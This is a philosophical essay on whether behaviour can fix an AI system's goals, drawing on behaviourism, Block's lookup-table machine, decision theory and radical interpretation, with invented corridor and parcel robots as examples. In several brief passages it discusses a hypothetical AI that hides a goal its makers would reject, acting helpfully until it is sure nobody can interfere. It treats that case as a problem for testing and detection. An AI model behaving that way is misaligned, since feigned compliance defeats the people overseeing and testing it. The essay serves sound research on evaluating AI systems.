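# Can behavioural evidence fix the goals an AI system has?

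## What it would take for behaviour to fix a goal

People explain much of what animals and other people do by saying what they want. For example, a dog digs because it wants a bone. Researchers now explain the behaviour of AI systems in the same way, and it can matter a lot whether they are right. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers holds that AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, requires knowing a system's goals and its models of the world. He equates the goals with desires and the models with beliefs.

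The easiest evidence to get is how a system behaves when people use or test it. People disagree about whether this is enough. A system with a goal its makers would reject might still act helpfully because doing so serves that goal for now. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes behavioural success as "an increasingly weak signal of alignment" (alignment being, roughly, the match between a system's goals and what people intend for it). But anyone who worries about this already assumes that the system has a goal, and that the goal is something more than the behaviour. Philosophers argued about both assumptions, as applied to people and imaginary machines, long before language models existed.

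In an invented example, an office robot starts each run at a fork between two corridors and always takes the left one. The left corridor leads to both the robot's charger and the post room, while the right corridor leads to neither. The robot's goal may be to recharge or to reach the post room, or it may have no goal at all.

### Evidence for a goal, or the goal itself

Behaviour might fix the robot's goal by being evidence of it, as footprints are evidence of who crossed a garden. The visitor would have crossed the garden even if the ground had been too hard to take a print. Or having the goal might consist in behaving a certain way, as winning an election consists in having the most votes. In that case, the votes are not merely a sign of some further fact about who won.

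The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes the claim that behaviour warrants attributing a belief from the claim that believing consists in behaviour, and calls the step from the first to the second short and in some ways appealing. Hardly anyone denies that behaviour is evidence about minds. The claim that wanting something consists in behaving a certain way is much stronger, and it changes what wants can explain. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Brad, who behaves jealously at little provocation. Ordinarily one would guess that jealousy causes the behaviour. But if Brad's jealousy just is his tendency to behave that way, it cannot be the cause, since nothing causes itself. Likewise, on this view, "the robot goes left because it wants to recharge" would only redescribe the pattern of left turns, not explain what produces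 it.

The two readings also differ over what we could learn from the robot's internals. If behaviour is only evidence of a goal, a discovery about the internals could overturn a conclusion that a thousand runs had supported, whereas if the goal consists in the behaviour, the same discovery could at most explain how the robot comes to have it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes behavioural methods for detecting goals in AI systems, which estimate goals from observation, from mechanistic ones, which search for goals in a model's internal states, and finds problems with both.

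### Record, disposition and capacity

"Behaviour" can also be understood more or less broadly. In the narrowest sense, it is the record of what the system has done, such as turning left in each of 400 runs. In a broader sense, it is the system's behavioural disposition, which is what it would do in response to each possible input, including inputs it never receives. This covers what the robot would do if someone moved the charger to the right-hand corridor overnight.

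The philosopher Ned Block gives a rough way to write down such a disposition in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He treats it as a set of conditionals, perhaps infinitely many: if the system receives input *i*₁, it emits output *o*₁; if it receives *i*₂, it emits *o*₂; and so on. Block is discussing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He points out that passing the test is not conclusive evidence that a machine has a disposition to pass, because it may have passed by accident, and that failing is not conclusive evidence that it lacks one.

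A behavioural capacity is what a system could do if certain internal conditions held. Block writes it with the internal state inside the conditional: if the system is in state *s* and input *i* comes, it emits *o*. In people the relevant states include beliefs, desires and working limbs, and the absence of curare, a paralysing poison, from the blood. In a machine they may include nothing more than intact fuses. A corridor robot with a blown fuse in its steering has no disposition to turn right but may keep the capacity. There has to be some limit on which internal conditions one may vary, as Block notes, or everything would have the capacity for almost anything. (With a new arm bolted on, the robot could open doors. It does not follow that it can open doors now.)

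To learn about a system's goals, we should usually look at its dispositions rather than its capacities, because systems with the same capacities can have different motivations. Block gives the example of an intelligent machine whose program makes it believe that acting intelligently is against its interest. The machine can give clever answers but isn't disposed to, and someone who knew only its capacities would know nothing about that reluctance.

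Computer scientists call the formal version of the full disposition a policy. It is a function from a system's inputs so far to its next output, or to probabilities over outputs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, write it as π(*d* | *c*), where *c* is all the inputs the AI receives and π gives the probability of each decision *d*. For a language model, the input is the text so far, split into tokens (words and word fragments), and the output is a probability for each possible next token. No record of behaviour comes close to covering every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

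Many current language models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also output, and the model produces each token of it by the same function that produces the answer, so a policy covers both. The reasoning can also influence the answer, since the model takes in its own earlier text as part of the next input. Readers often take the reasoning as a report of what goes on inside the model, but more text of the same kind cannot by itself show whether the report is accurate. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviourist psychologists treated people's reports of their own thoughts and feelings as potentially useful data whose causes also needed study.

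### Desires, goals and rewards

A desire is a state directed at some outcome that, together with beliefs, tends to produce action towards that outcome. Pettit (1998) observes in *Desire* that accounts like this identify desire by its role alongside belief rather than by any particular feeling.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with a simpler theory that doesn't mention belief, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics reply that a woman who tends to stutter would then count as wanting to stutter. The corridor robot would likewise want the charger, the post room and every other regular result of its left turns, including wear on the left-hand carpet. A more careful version says that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. This version no longer implies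 that the woman wants to stutter, but it means that nobody can say what the robot desires without also saying what it believes.

A goal is an outcome that a system pursues, whether or not it feels anything. "Goal" is a more cautious word than "desire" for an AI system, because some theories of desire require feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that if desire consists in dispositions to pleasure and displeasure, and AI systems cannot be conscious, then it would seem that they cannot have desires. They might still have goals, since they might still pursue outcomes.

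A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or step, and researchers use the term in two different ways. In reinforcement learning, engineers use one to score a system's behaviour, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Other researchers start from finished behaviour and propose a reward function as a hypothesis about what that behaviour is good at maximising. If training rewarded something, it does not follow that the system wants it, though this is an easy mistake to make.

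Suppose that engineers trained the corridor robot by giving it a point whenever it reached the charger. In that building, turning left, finding the charger and finding the post room are all rules that earn every available point. We therefore cannot tell from the points which rule the robot learned, and none of the rules needs to refer to points. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly remarks that "reduce training loss" (loss is the measure of error that training drives down) is an obvious candidate for a language model's goal, but is so abstract that one would not necessarily expect it to be part of the model's psychology. A mismatch between what training rewards and what a system learns to do can have practical consequences, as in goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues something other than what its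 designers intended.

According to Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The creature itself must have those representations. If an engineer's program gives a robot points that the robot never represents, those points would not obviously meet this condition.

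### Gaps in the evidence and gaps in the facts

Behaviour can leave a goal open in two ways. One is that the evidence underdetermines the answer, meaning it fits several hypotheses, one of which may still be true. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. The shopper still bought a particular combination, and looking in the bag would reveal it.

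The answer may also be indeterminate, with no fact about which of the competing descriptions is true. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought this was so for some ascriptions of belief. His example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, is a professed belief in the essential nobility of man, which may be hard to tell from lip service. Quine held that in such a case nothing in the person's nervous system, and hence nothing in what the person does or would do, decides whether the belief is real. More testing would therefore not help. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* allows that the same may be true of AI systems, with many attributions of belief yielding identical predictions in the situations that matter and no "ground truth" about which belief the system really has.

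Whether behaviour leaves a system's goal indeterminate or only underdetermined depends partly on what goals are. If having a goal consists in having the right disposition, then any question about the goal that the full disposition leaves open has no answer, because no other fact could settle it. If a goal is an internal state that underlies the disposition, the same question may have an answer that behaviour doesn't reveal, and examining the system's internals might reveal it.

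### Three questions about the robot

Observed behaviour does not settle the corridor robot's full disposition. The charger and the post room were on the left in all 400 runs, so the record fits a robot that would follow the charger if it were moved just as well as one that would still go left.

Bellot and colleagues show that such a gap can remain even under very generous assumptions. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what outcome the AI aims to maximise and sees how each treatment works out in the original patients, and the AI predicts those effects correctly. The AI must then treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the world that match every earlier observation but make different predictions for these patients. Their equations give the two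 treatments expected scores of 0.2 and 0.8 on one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 on the other. An observer who cannot tell which model the AI has therefore cannot tell which treatment it will choose, even when they know its goal. They also derive a condition under which an observer can rule some decisions out. This gap is due to missing evidence, since there is a fact about what the corridor robot would do with the charger on the right, and anyone can find it out by moving the charger.

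The full disposition does not by itself settle which goal the system has. Suppose that testers have now moved everything and established that the robot would go left on every possible input. It might want the charger and believe, whatever its camera shows, that the charger is on the left. It might want the post room and believe the same about that, or it might simply want to be in the left corridor. All three explanations predict the same turns. If the robot instead followed the charger around the building and ignored the post room, the charger would be a much better guess, but only because strange and stubborn beliefs seem a poor explanation of such a robot. That judgement relies on an assumption about the robot's beliefs that goes beyond the list of its turns.

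The full disposition may not settle whether the system has any goal at all. The robot that follows the charger might hold a map, mark the charger on it and work out a route. It might instead hold an enormous list that pairs every possible sequence of camera images with a command to the wheels, and look up the next command each time. The two robots would make the same turns in every situation, but it is far from obvious that the second one has a goal. (Block's case against behaviourism rests on a conversational machine of this second sort.) Agreeing on sensible beliefs for the robot would not remove this doubt, because the doubt is about whether there is a goal to identify.

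Four views of the mind bear on these questions, and some of them are compatible. Behaviourism is the view that mental states consist in behaviour or behavioural dispositions. On this view, two robots with all the same behavioural dispositions cannot differ in what they want.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other internal states, just as a hard drive is defined by its job in a computer, whatever it is made of. A functionalist would ask whether some state of the robot plays the causal role of a desire.

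Representationalism requires something more specific inside the system. On this view, a system that desires something must have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. A representationalist would look for a state in the robot that represents the charger or the post room and helps to steer the wheels.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Daniel Dennett, one of its leading defenders, adds that attributing beliefs and desires to the system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. *AI Wellbeing* cites this condition to rule out thermometers. It is also hard to see how a robot that only ever turns left could meet it.

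## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many pairs of belief and desire

A robot that goes left on every possible input might want to reach the charger or the post room, depending on where it believes the corridors lead. In 1957 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each raised this kind of objection to behaviourist accounts of the human mind. Block calls it probably the most influential argument against behaviourism.

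Suppose a behaviourist says that wanting an ice-cream cone is just having certain dispositions, such as a disposition to grasp a cone when offered one. A woman who wants a cone will not grasp it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease and the offer is a joke. She may also leave it if she knows it is a cone but would hate to owe the giver a favour. She wants ice cream just as much in these cases as in the ordinary one, but she is disposed to act differently.

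The behaviourist can add that she would grasp the cone if she believes it is a cone and has no stronger conflicting desire. But now the definition of a desire mentions a belief and other desires, which were also supposed to reduce to behaviour. Defining belief first doesn't help. Schlosser points out in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that the obvious behavioural account of belief is that people believe whatever they would assert if asked, and people don't always want to say what they believe. So the account of belief has to mention desire.

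Schlosser thinks behaviourists can escape this circle by defining all the states at once. A definition of pain would say that the person has internal states *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, that damage to the body tends to cause *x*₁, and that *x*₁ tends to cause wincing, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Being in pain is then being in *x*₁, and the definition contains no other word for a mental state. Functionalists use the same device. But the *x*s are internal properties that underlie the person's dispositions, whereas Gilbert Ryle, the best-known behaviourist philosopher, had insisted that having a disposition does not mean being in any particular state. And if two robots can have the same dispositions but different internal states, then under a definition like this, behaviour alone no longer fixes what a robot wants.

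The objection shows that no desire leads to a particular behaviour by itself. But it leaves open whether all of a person's behavioural dispositions fix their beliefs and desires jointly.

### People who never show pain

*Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965) gives reasons to doubt that behavioural evidence can fix an agent's goals. Its example concerns pain, but the reasoning carries over to desire. Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", adults who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat, for what they regard as important ideological reasons. They sometimes admit to being in pain, but in calm, pleasant voices.

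A behaviourist could reply that the community's children still cry when they are hurt, which is enough to tie pain to behaviour in the species. So Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language, knowing their multiplication tables and sharing their parents' views about pain, so that nobody shows the ordinary responses at any age. He then imagines that we convert one adult to our way of life, and the man starts to wince but reports that his pains are no more intense than before. On the behaviourist's view, it is proper to say that the whole species feels pain only because this one man lived, which Putnam finds absurd. In the most extreme version of the story, which the Royal Institute of Philosophy also describes, the spartans stop talking about pain altogether and still feel it.

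Putnam argues that pain is normally a cause of these responses, just as a virus causes the symptoms of polio. When doctors discovered the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The meaning of "polio" had not changed, because doctors had always used the word for whatever disease caused the symptoms.

Schlosser thinks a behaviourist can avoid the spartan counterexample but not the underlying problem. The behaviourist could say, for example, that the spartans do have a disposition to wince and their training only masks it, just as a fragile glass remains fragile when it is packed too well to break. But the spartans' pain is masked by a desire not to show it, so nobody can explain how their pain relates to their behaviour without mentioning another mental state.

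In the converse case, people feel no pain but would behave in every situation as if they did. More generally, Block says that someone who has a mental state and ordinary preferences can have the same dispositions as someone who lacks the state but gives infinite weight to seeming to have it. The same applies to desires, so a robot that wants to deliver the post acts just like one that wants only to seem to want this.

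The pretender must give infinite weight to keeping up the act, or at least more weight than it gives to anything that could compete with it. Otherwise, it would drop the act in some possible situation. No input would distinguish a perfect actor, in Putnam's sense, from a sincere system. An AI system that behaves helpfully but would stop once it was sure that nobody could interfere is therefore not a perfect actor. Its disposition differs from a sincere system's, and testers have merely not found the input that reveals the difference.

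Block says that philosophers "generally and rightly" regard these arguments as decisive refutations of behaviourist analyses of belief, desire and pain. That seems right for definitions that take the states one by one. But the argument from perfect actors works only if we agree that the actors feel pain, and a determined behaviourist could refuse to agree. The next argument is arithmetical, so it doesn't need any such intuition.

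### The same choices from different odds and values

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent gives each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a value, or utility. To find the expected value of an act, we multiply the value of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected value.

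Suppose the corridor robot has a new job. Every morning either a van leaves an ordinary parcel in the post room or a courier leaves an urgent parcel in the lobby, but never both. The robot must choose where to wait before it knows which is coming, and if it waits in the wrong place it gets nothing. It always waits in the post room. Here are two explanations:

| | Probability of van, courier | Value of waiting in the post room, by state | Value of waiting in the lobby, by state | Expected values |
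|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8, 0.2 | 10, 0 | 0, 30 | 8 and 6 |
| Second | 0.5, 0.5 | 16, 0 | 0, 12 | 8 and 6 |

The first explanation is that the robot wants the urgent parcel three times as much as the ordinary one but thinks the courier is unlikely to come. The second is that it wants the ordinary parcel more and thinks the van and the courier are equally likely to come. The robot's preferred parcel differs between the two explanations, but both predict the same choice by the same margin.

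Nothing depends on these particular numbers. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of state *s* on the first explanation and *u*(*x*) the value of outcome *x*. Now pick any other probabilities *p*′(*s*), as long as no state that could occur gets zero. We want new values *u*′ that leave each state's contribution to the total unchanged, so that

*p*′(*s*) · *u*′(*x*, *s*) = *p*(*s*) · *u*(*x*).

Dividing both sides by *p*′(*s*) gives

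*u*′(*x*, *s*) = *p*(*s*) · *u*(*x*) / *p*′(*s*),

or *u*′ = *pu*/*p*′ for short. In the example, the values in the van state go up by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which takes 10 to 16. The values in the courier state go down by a factor of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which takes 30 to 12. Since each state contributes what it did before, every act has the same expected value as before. This includes acts that nobody will ever offer the robot, so a complete list of its dispositions to choose would not separate the explanations either. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out this construction and notes that infinitely many pairs of probabilities and values fit the same choices. (Researchers who try to recover a reward function from a policy face a similar trade-off, between the reward and the planner that acts on it.)

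The two explanations can still predict the same behaviour after the robot learns something. Suppose it gets a notice from the depot, and the depot is twice as likely to send this notice on a courier morning as on a van morning. If the robot updates its probabilities in the standard way, then under the first explanation it now assigns 2/3 to the van and 1/3 to the courier, so the post room is worth about 6.7 and the lobby 10. Under the second, it assigns 1/3 to the van and 2/3 to the courier, and the values are about 5.3 and 8. Both explanations predict that the robot will switch to the lobby.

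In an example from Baccelli, a person is indifferent between a bet that gives her prize *x* if some event happens and prize *y* if it doesn't, and a bet with the prizes swapped, whatever the two prizes are. Her choices suggest that she thinks the event has a probability of one half, but they also fit a probability of one third if every prize is worth twice as much to her when the event happens. This needn't involve odd tastes. If the event changes the exchange rate between two currencies, someone who counts the prizes in one currency can infer a probability of one half, while someone who counts them in the other can infer one third.

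### Does a prize have the same value in every state?

A tester might try to separate the two explanations of the robot by swapping the parcels, so that the van brings the urgent one and the courier brings the ordinary one. If a parcel's value doesn't depend on which vehicle brings it, the first explanation now gives the post room 0.8 × 30 = 24 and the lobby 0.2 × 10 = 2. The second gives 0.5 × 12 = 6 and 0.5 × 16 = 8, so it predicts that the robot will move to the lobby. If the robot stays in the post room, that appears to refute the second explanation.

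The second explanation still fits every choice if we let the value of a parcel depend on the vehicle. Under the general rule, an urgent parcel is worth 48 to the robot when the van brings it and 12 when the courier does, and an ordinary parcel from the courier is worth only 4. With those values the second explanation also gives 24 and 2, though it has become a strange explanation.

The best-known theorem in this area depends on ruling such explanations out. In 1954 the statistician L. J. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same value in every state. No observed choice supports that assumption because, as Baccelli points out, the rival representations describe the same preferences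 and so satisfy the same axioms. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, likewise found that the probabilities in Savage's framework are no longer unique if values may vary with events. Frank Ramsey, who tried to measure belief through choice before Savage did, began with an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Baccelli argues that Ramsey was only making the same assumption at a different point.

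The assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state is often harmless. It would be odd for a robot to care whether its parcel came in a van. In other cases the assumption is false, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain. We could describe the outcomes more finely, so that the prize is staying dry in a shower rather than having an umbrella, but this causes a problem for Savage's further requirement that for every outcome there be an act that produces it in every state. *Context-Dependent Utilities* reproduces his example of a cook with five eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Savage's requirement would give the cook an act that yields a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Nobody can offer the cook that act, so we can't observe whether the cook would choose it.

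Letting the robot influence which state comes about may be another way to learn its beliefs. Suppose the van and the courier would bring the same parcel to the same place. On the first explanation, the robot has no reason to care which comes. On the second, the parcel is worth four times as much from the van, so the robot should ring the depot and ask for the van if it can. This test needs assumptions too, because the second explanation could still be right if the robot doesn't ring but thinks ringing would make no difference. Some economists hold that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent has this kind of influence. Baccelli argues instead that influence may be enough but isn't necessary, and that the problem is less severe for agents whose choices depart from expected utility theory.

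### Assigning beliefs and desires together

Donald Davidson and David Lewis accepted that no desire has its own characteristic behaviour, and they concluded that an interpreter should assign beliefs and desires together, choosing the combination that best satisfies some general constraints. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that someone interpreting an unknown language must work out what the speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, and he used decision theory as a model for how to do this.

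In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including facts about his brain, but nothing about his mind or language. The task is to work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis proposes six constraints on the solution. His aim is to explain how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, not to give real investigators a method.

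The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis states this in terms of expected utility. Nothing else Karl could do at a given time should have higher expected utility than what he does, according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. The principle doesn't rule out either explanation of the parcel robot, because both make waiting in the post room the best choice, and both also give the same result for every other choice.

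Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, show that the problem remains even in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the version Lewis and Davidson had in mind. If an agent's desires have an upper limit, preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only the products of probabilities and utilities. In their example, Karla considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same with Copenhagen in place of London. Karla may well be more confident of the second, but even an interpreter who knew every choice she was disposed to make could not rule out that she is more confident of the first.

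Other decision theories do give a unique answer, but each has a drawback. Savage's theory needs preferences about impossible acts. James Joyce supplements Jeffrey's theory with a basic relation of being more confident in one thing than another, which an interpreter cannot derive from choices. Richard Bradley adds preferences among conditionals, such as preferring to learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken rather than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can easily offer someone chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal a preference between the two "if" statements. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that existing theories leave the interpretation open, demand too much of ordinary agents, or rely on facts about the mind that the interpreter was supposed to work out.

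Under the crude form of Lewis's Principle of Charity, we attribute our own beliefs and desires to Karl as far as the other constraints allow. Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences in experience. In this version, a single method of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. A single set of basic values should also yield our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's given his. Suppose the robot has kept a log of 100 mornings and the van came on 80 of them. We would put the chance of a van at about 0.8, and so would the robot if it learns as we do, which would rule out the second explanation.

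Lewis himself applies the principle of charity only approximately, because training can change how a person learns and what they value. Some people, for example, learn to like raw eel. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that to know what Karla ought to conclude from her evidence, the interpreter must know what she takes that evidence to be and what she believed beforehand, and these are already facts about her mind. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that interpretation requires charity at all. He argues that if Davidson were right that we have to take people's beliefs to be largely true, the sceptical worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world could not arise, and clearly it does.

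For AI systems, charity about desires seems much harder to justify than charity about beliefs. If engineers know what data a system has and how it updates its beliefs, they have some reason to think that it learns roughly as we do. But assuming that its basic values are roughly ours would take for granted what people test AI systems to find out.

Lewis's other four constraints concern language:

- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to should have a shared practice of saying things only when they are true, and of expecting this from one another.
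- Generativity: the meanings we assign to Karl's sentences should follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: the sentences Karl is disposed to utter should normally express things he believes.
- The Triangle Principle: Karl's beliefs and desires should come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

If the robot prints "the van will probably come", Truthfulness and Manifestation seem to favour the first explanation. But a defender of the second can say that the robot uses "probably" for any chance of one half or more. Generativity and the Triangle Principle don't exclude this, since the rule is simple and we can translate the word accordingly. The defender can also say that the robot wants to mislead us. To be true of people, Manifestation must make an exception for those with a special reason for deception or secrecy. But whether the robot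 has such a reason is part of what we are trying to discover, and a perfect actor always has one. In the method Lewis prefers, the interpreter settles the beliefs and desires first, using only Rationalization and Charity, and treats speech as more behaviour to explain. The interpreter assigns meanings afterwards, so they can't help choose between the two explanations.

According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, Robert Williams objected that the facts about choice fit "bubble interpretations", on which a person thinks events beyond their immediate surroundings are very unlikely and doesn't care about them. He has more recently defended radical interpretation by proposing that the interpreter pick the beliefs and desires that make the person most responsive to reasons, which requires more than choosing consistently. The second explanation of the parcel robot does badly by this standard, because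 the log is a reason to expect the van, and it is hard to think of a reason to value an urgent parcel at 48 from a van and 12 from a courier. Hattiangadi has replied that the proposal still leaves a person's beliefs and desires underdetermined.

I think it is sensible to avoid ascribing strange values when interpreting people, because people mostly want things for reasons that other people recognise, but a trained system might not. The more firmly an interpreter refuses to ascribe strange values, the less useful the method is for finding out whether a system has them. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) raises a related difficulty. It says that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl, the person being interpreted, is a member of a kind, not a unique being. We can compare a person with billions of others, but it is much less clear which other systems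 belong to the same kind as a newly trained robot.

### How much indeterminacy to accept

If several packages of belief and desire still satisfy the constraints, we could conclude that there is no fact about which is correct. Quine took this view of meaning. As Byrne explains in *Interpretivism*, Quine argued that a translator who knew all of a speaker's behavioural dispositions could still not settle what the speaker's words mean. He thought nothing else could settle it either, so he concluded that there are no facts about meaning. Davidson and the interpretationist Dennett each accepted a version of this view.

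Davidson thought the indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Some critics have doubted that it is so superficial, and the parcel robot example suggests that they are right. Changing the temperature scale never changes which of two rooms is warmer, and doubling all the robot's values would likewise leave every comparison as it was. But the rule *u*′ = *pu*/*p*′ multiplies the values in different states by different amounts, so the robot prefers the urgent parcel as the courier brings it under one explanation, and the ordinary parcel as the van brings it under the other.

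Lewis allowed that a person's desires may be indeterminate when no interpretation fits all the constraints and there are several ways to compromise, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, they would have proved "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, defends Lewis's theory and argues that many of the usual objections misunderstand how it works. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it would be foolhardy to wait for the missing constraint, because a constraint weak enough to hold of everyone who has beliefs and desires will leave too much open, and ordinary people will fail to meet one strong enough to give a single answer.

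Their argument assumes that there is a fact about what Karla believes. If there is such a fact about the parcel robot, it may lie in the robot's internals. An engineer might open the robot and find the number 0.8 stored next to the word "van". Lewis's description of Karl as a physical system would include details like that, but none of his six constraints gives them special weight.

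## Block's argument from a machine that looks up its answers

We could use a number stored inside the parcel robot to decide between the two explanations only if there can be more to a mind than its full pattern of behaviour. Block argued in 1981 that there can be, because two systems could respond alike in every possible situation even though one is fully intelligent and the other has no intelligence at all. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else. His argument concerns intelligence, so extending it to desires or goals takes further steps.

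### The behaviourist claim that survives

Block noticed that the usual objections to behaviourism, which appeal to perfect actors and to the way beliefs and desires combine, are only half effective against a behaviourist account of intelligence. An intelligent machine might hide its intelligence, so a disposition to act intelligently isn't necessary for being intelligent. But the objections don't refute the claim that the right disposition is sufficient. Someone who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, whereas keeping up a perfect pretence of intelligence in any conversation seems to require intelligence.

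Block thinks it would be unfair to behaviourists to reject this claim on the grounds that their accounts of belief and desire fail. A critic might do so by defining intelligence as having beliefs and desires that change in suitable ways in response to one another and to the senses. If behaviourist accounts of belief and desire fail, a behaviourist account of intelligence would then fail too. But Ryle held that a disposition is not a cause of anything, so a behaviourist of his kind has little reason to accept a definition on which mental states cause changes in one another. The behaviourist can instead define intelligence directly, by what a system would say.

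The Turing test, proposed in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), lets a human judge decide whether a machine passes, and people are easy to fool. Block's example is a program of about 200 lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitates a psychiatrist by looking for ranked keywords. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so someone who types that her father is afraid of everybody gets a stock reply about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply without using mental terms, which he regards as an enormous concession to them.

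Block also replaces dispositions with capacities, so that the account still covers intelligent beings that are paralysed or have a motive for hiding their intelligence. This brings internal states into the definition, which a strict behaviourist might reject. Block allows it because he wants to show that the view fails even with this concession.

The claim he sets out to refute is that anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks is intelligent.

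### How the machine works

Block considers every string of sentences that a human typist could type in an hour or less. The list of these strings is enormous but finite, because an hour's typing allows only so many combinations of letters. Most of the strings are rubbish, and Block keeps only those that read as a conversation in which one party, say the one who types every second sentence, always replies sensibly. Even nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge asks for it. In principle, a large and clever team with ample funding could write out the whole list.

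The machine stores the list on tape. Suppose the judge begins by asking whether it likes gardening. The machine finds the strings that begin with that question, picks one at random and types its second sentence, which might be "I did, before my knees went." The judge asks what it used to grow. The machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It continues like this for the rest of the hour. It only compares letters, and never analyses a sentence or works out a reply. Its replies still fit together because the team judged each string as a whole. If the judge later asks why it gave up gardening, the answer in every remaining string will be consistent with bad knees.

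Block expects that the team could make the conversations convincing only by imagining a particular person with a particular history. He suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her at a teletype and asked her to answer silly questions.

In another version the team writes a tree instead of a list. It writes one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, then one to each remark the judge could make next, and so on down every branch. This makes the tree much smaller than the list. If the judge had only ten possible remarks at each turn, with ten sensible replies to each, a list covering three exchanges would need a million strings, but a tree with one reply per remark would need only a thousand branches. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, adds that the machine can then look up its reply from the judge's remarks alone, since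 those determine its earlier replies. He also notes that the table must store delays, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and the judge could detect a machine that answered both at the same speed.

The argument also applies to machines that see and move rather than type. Block asks us to imagine Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. We would not call the Martians stupid for having such eyes. But a grid of dots allows only finitely many pictures, and so finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. A grid of ten by ten dots allows 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰, and a sequence of ten such pictures can take about 10³⁰¹ forms. A team could in principle list all the sequences and write down a movement for each. A corridor robot could then follow its charger around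 the building just by looking up its movements in the list.

### What follows if the machine is unintelligent

We can set out Block's argument like this:

1. The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to every sequence of remarks that fits into an hour.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. Therefore, the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.
4. An intelligent being could have the same behavioural dispositions and capacities as a machine of this kind.
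5. If so, what makes one intelligent and the other not is the processing that produces their responses.
6. Therefore, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block calls the view in the last line psychologism. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), many classes in the philosophy of AI now start from it.

Block argues that the machine itself does the responding, because the people who wrote the table never receive the judge's remarks. Everything they contributed was in the machine before the conversation began. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, but nobody credits the radio with a capacity to converse, and that person has to hear each question before replying.

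Line 4 needs more support, since the machine as first described might not respond exactly as any real person would. Block admits this and suggests that the team could base each entry on a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha. The machine would then reply as she would have.

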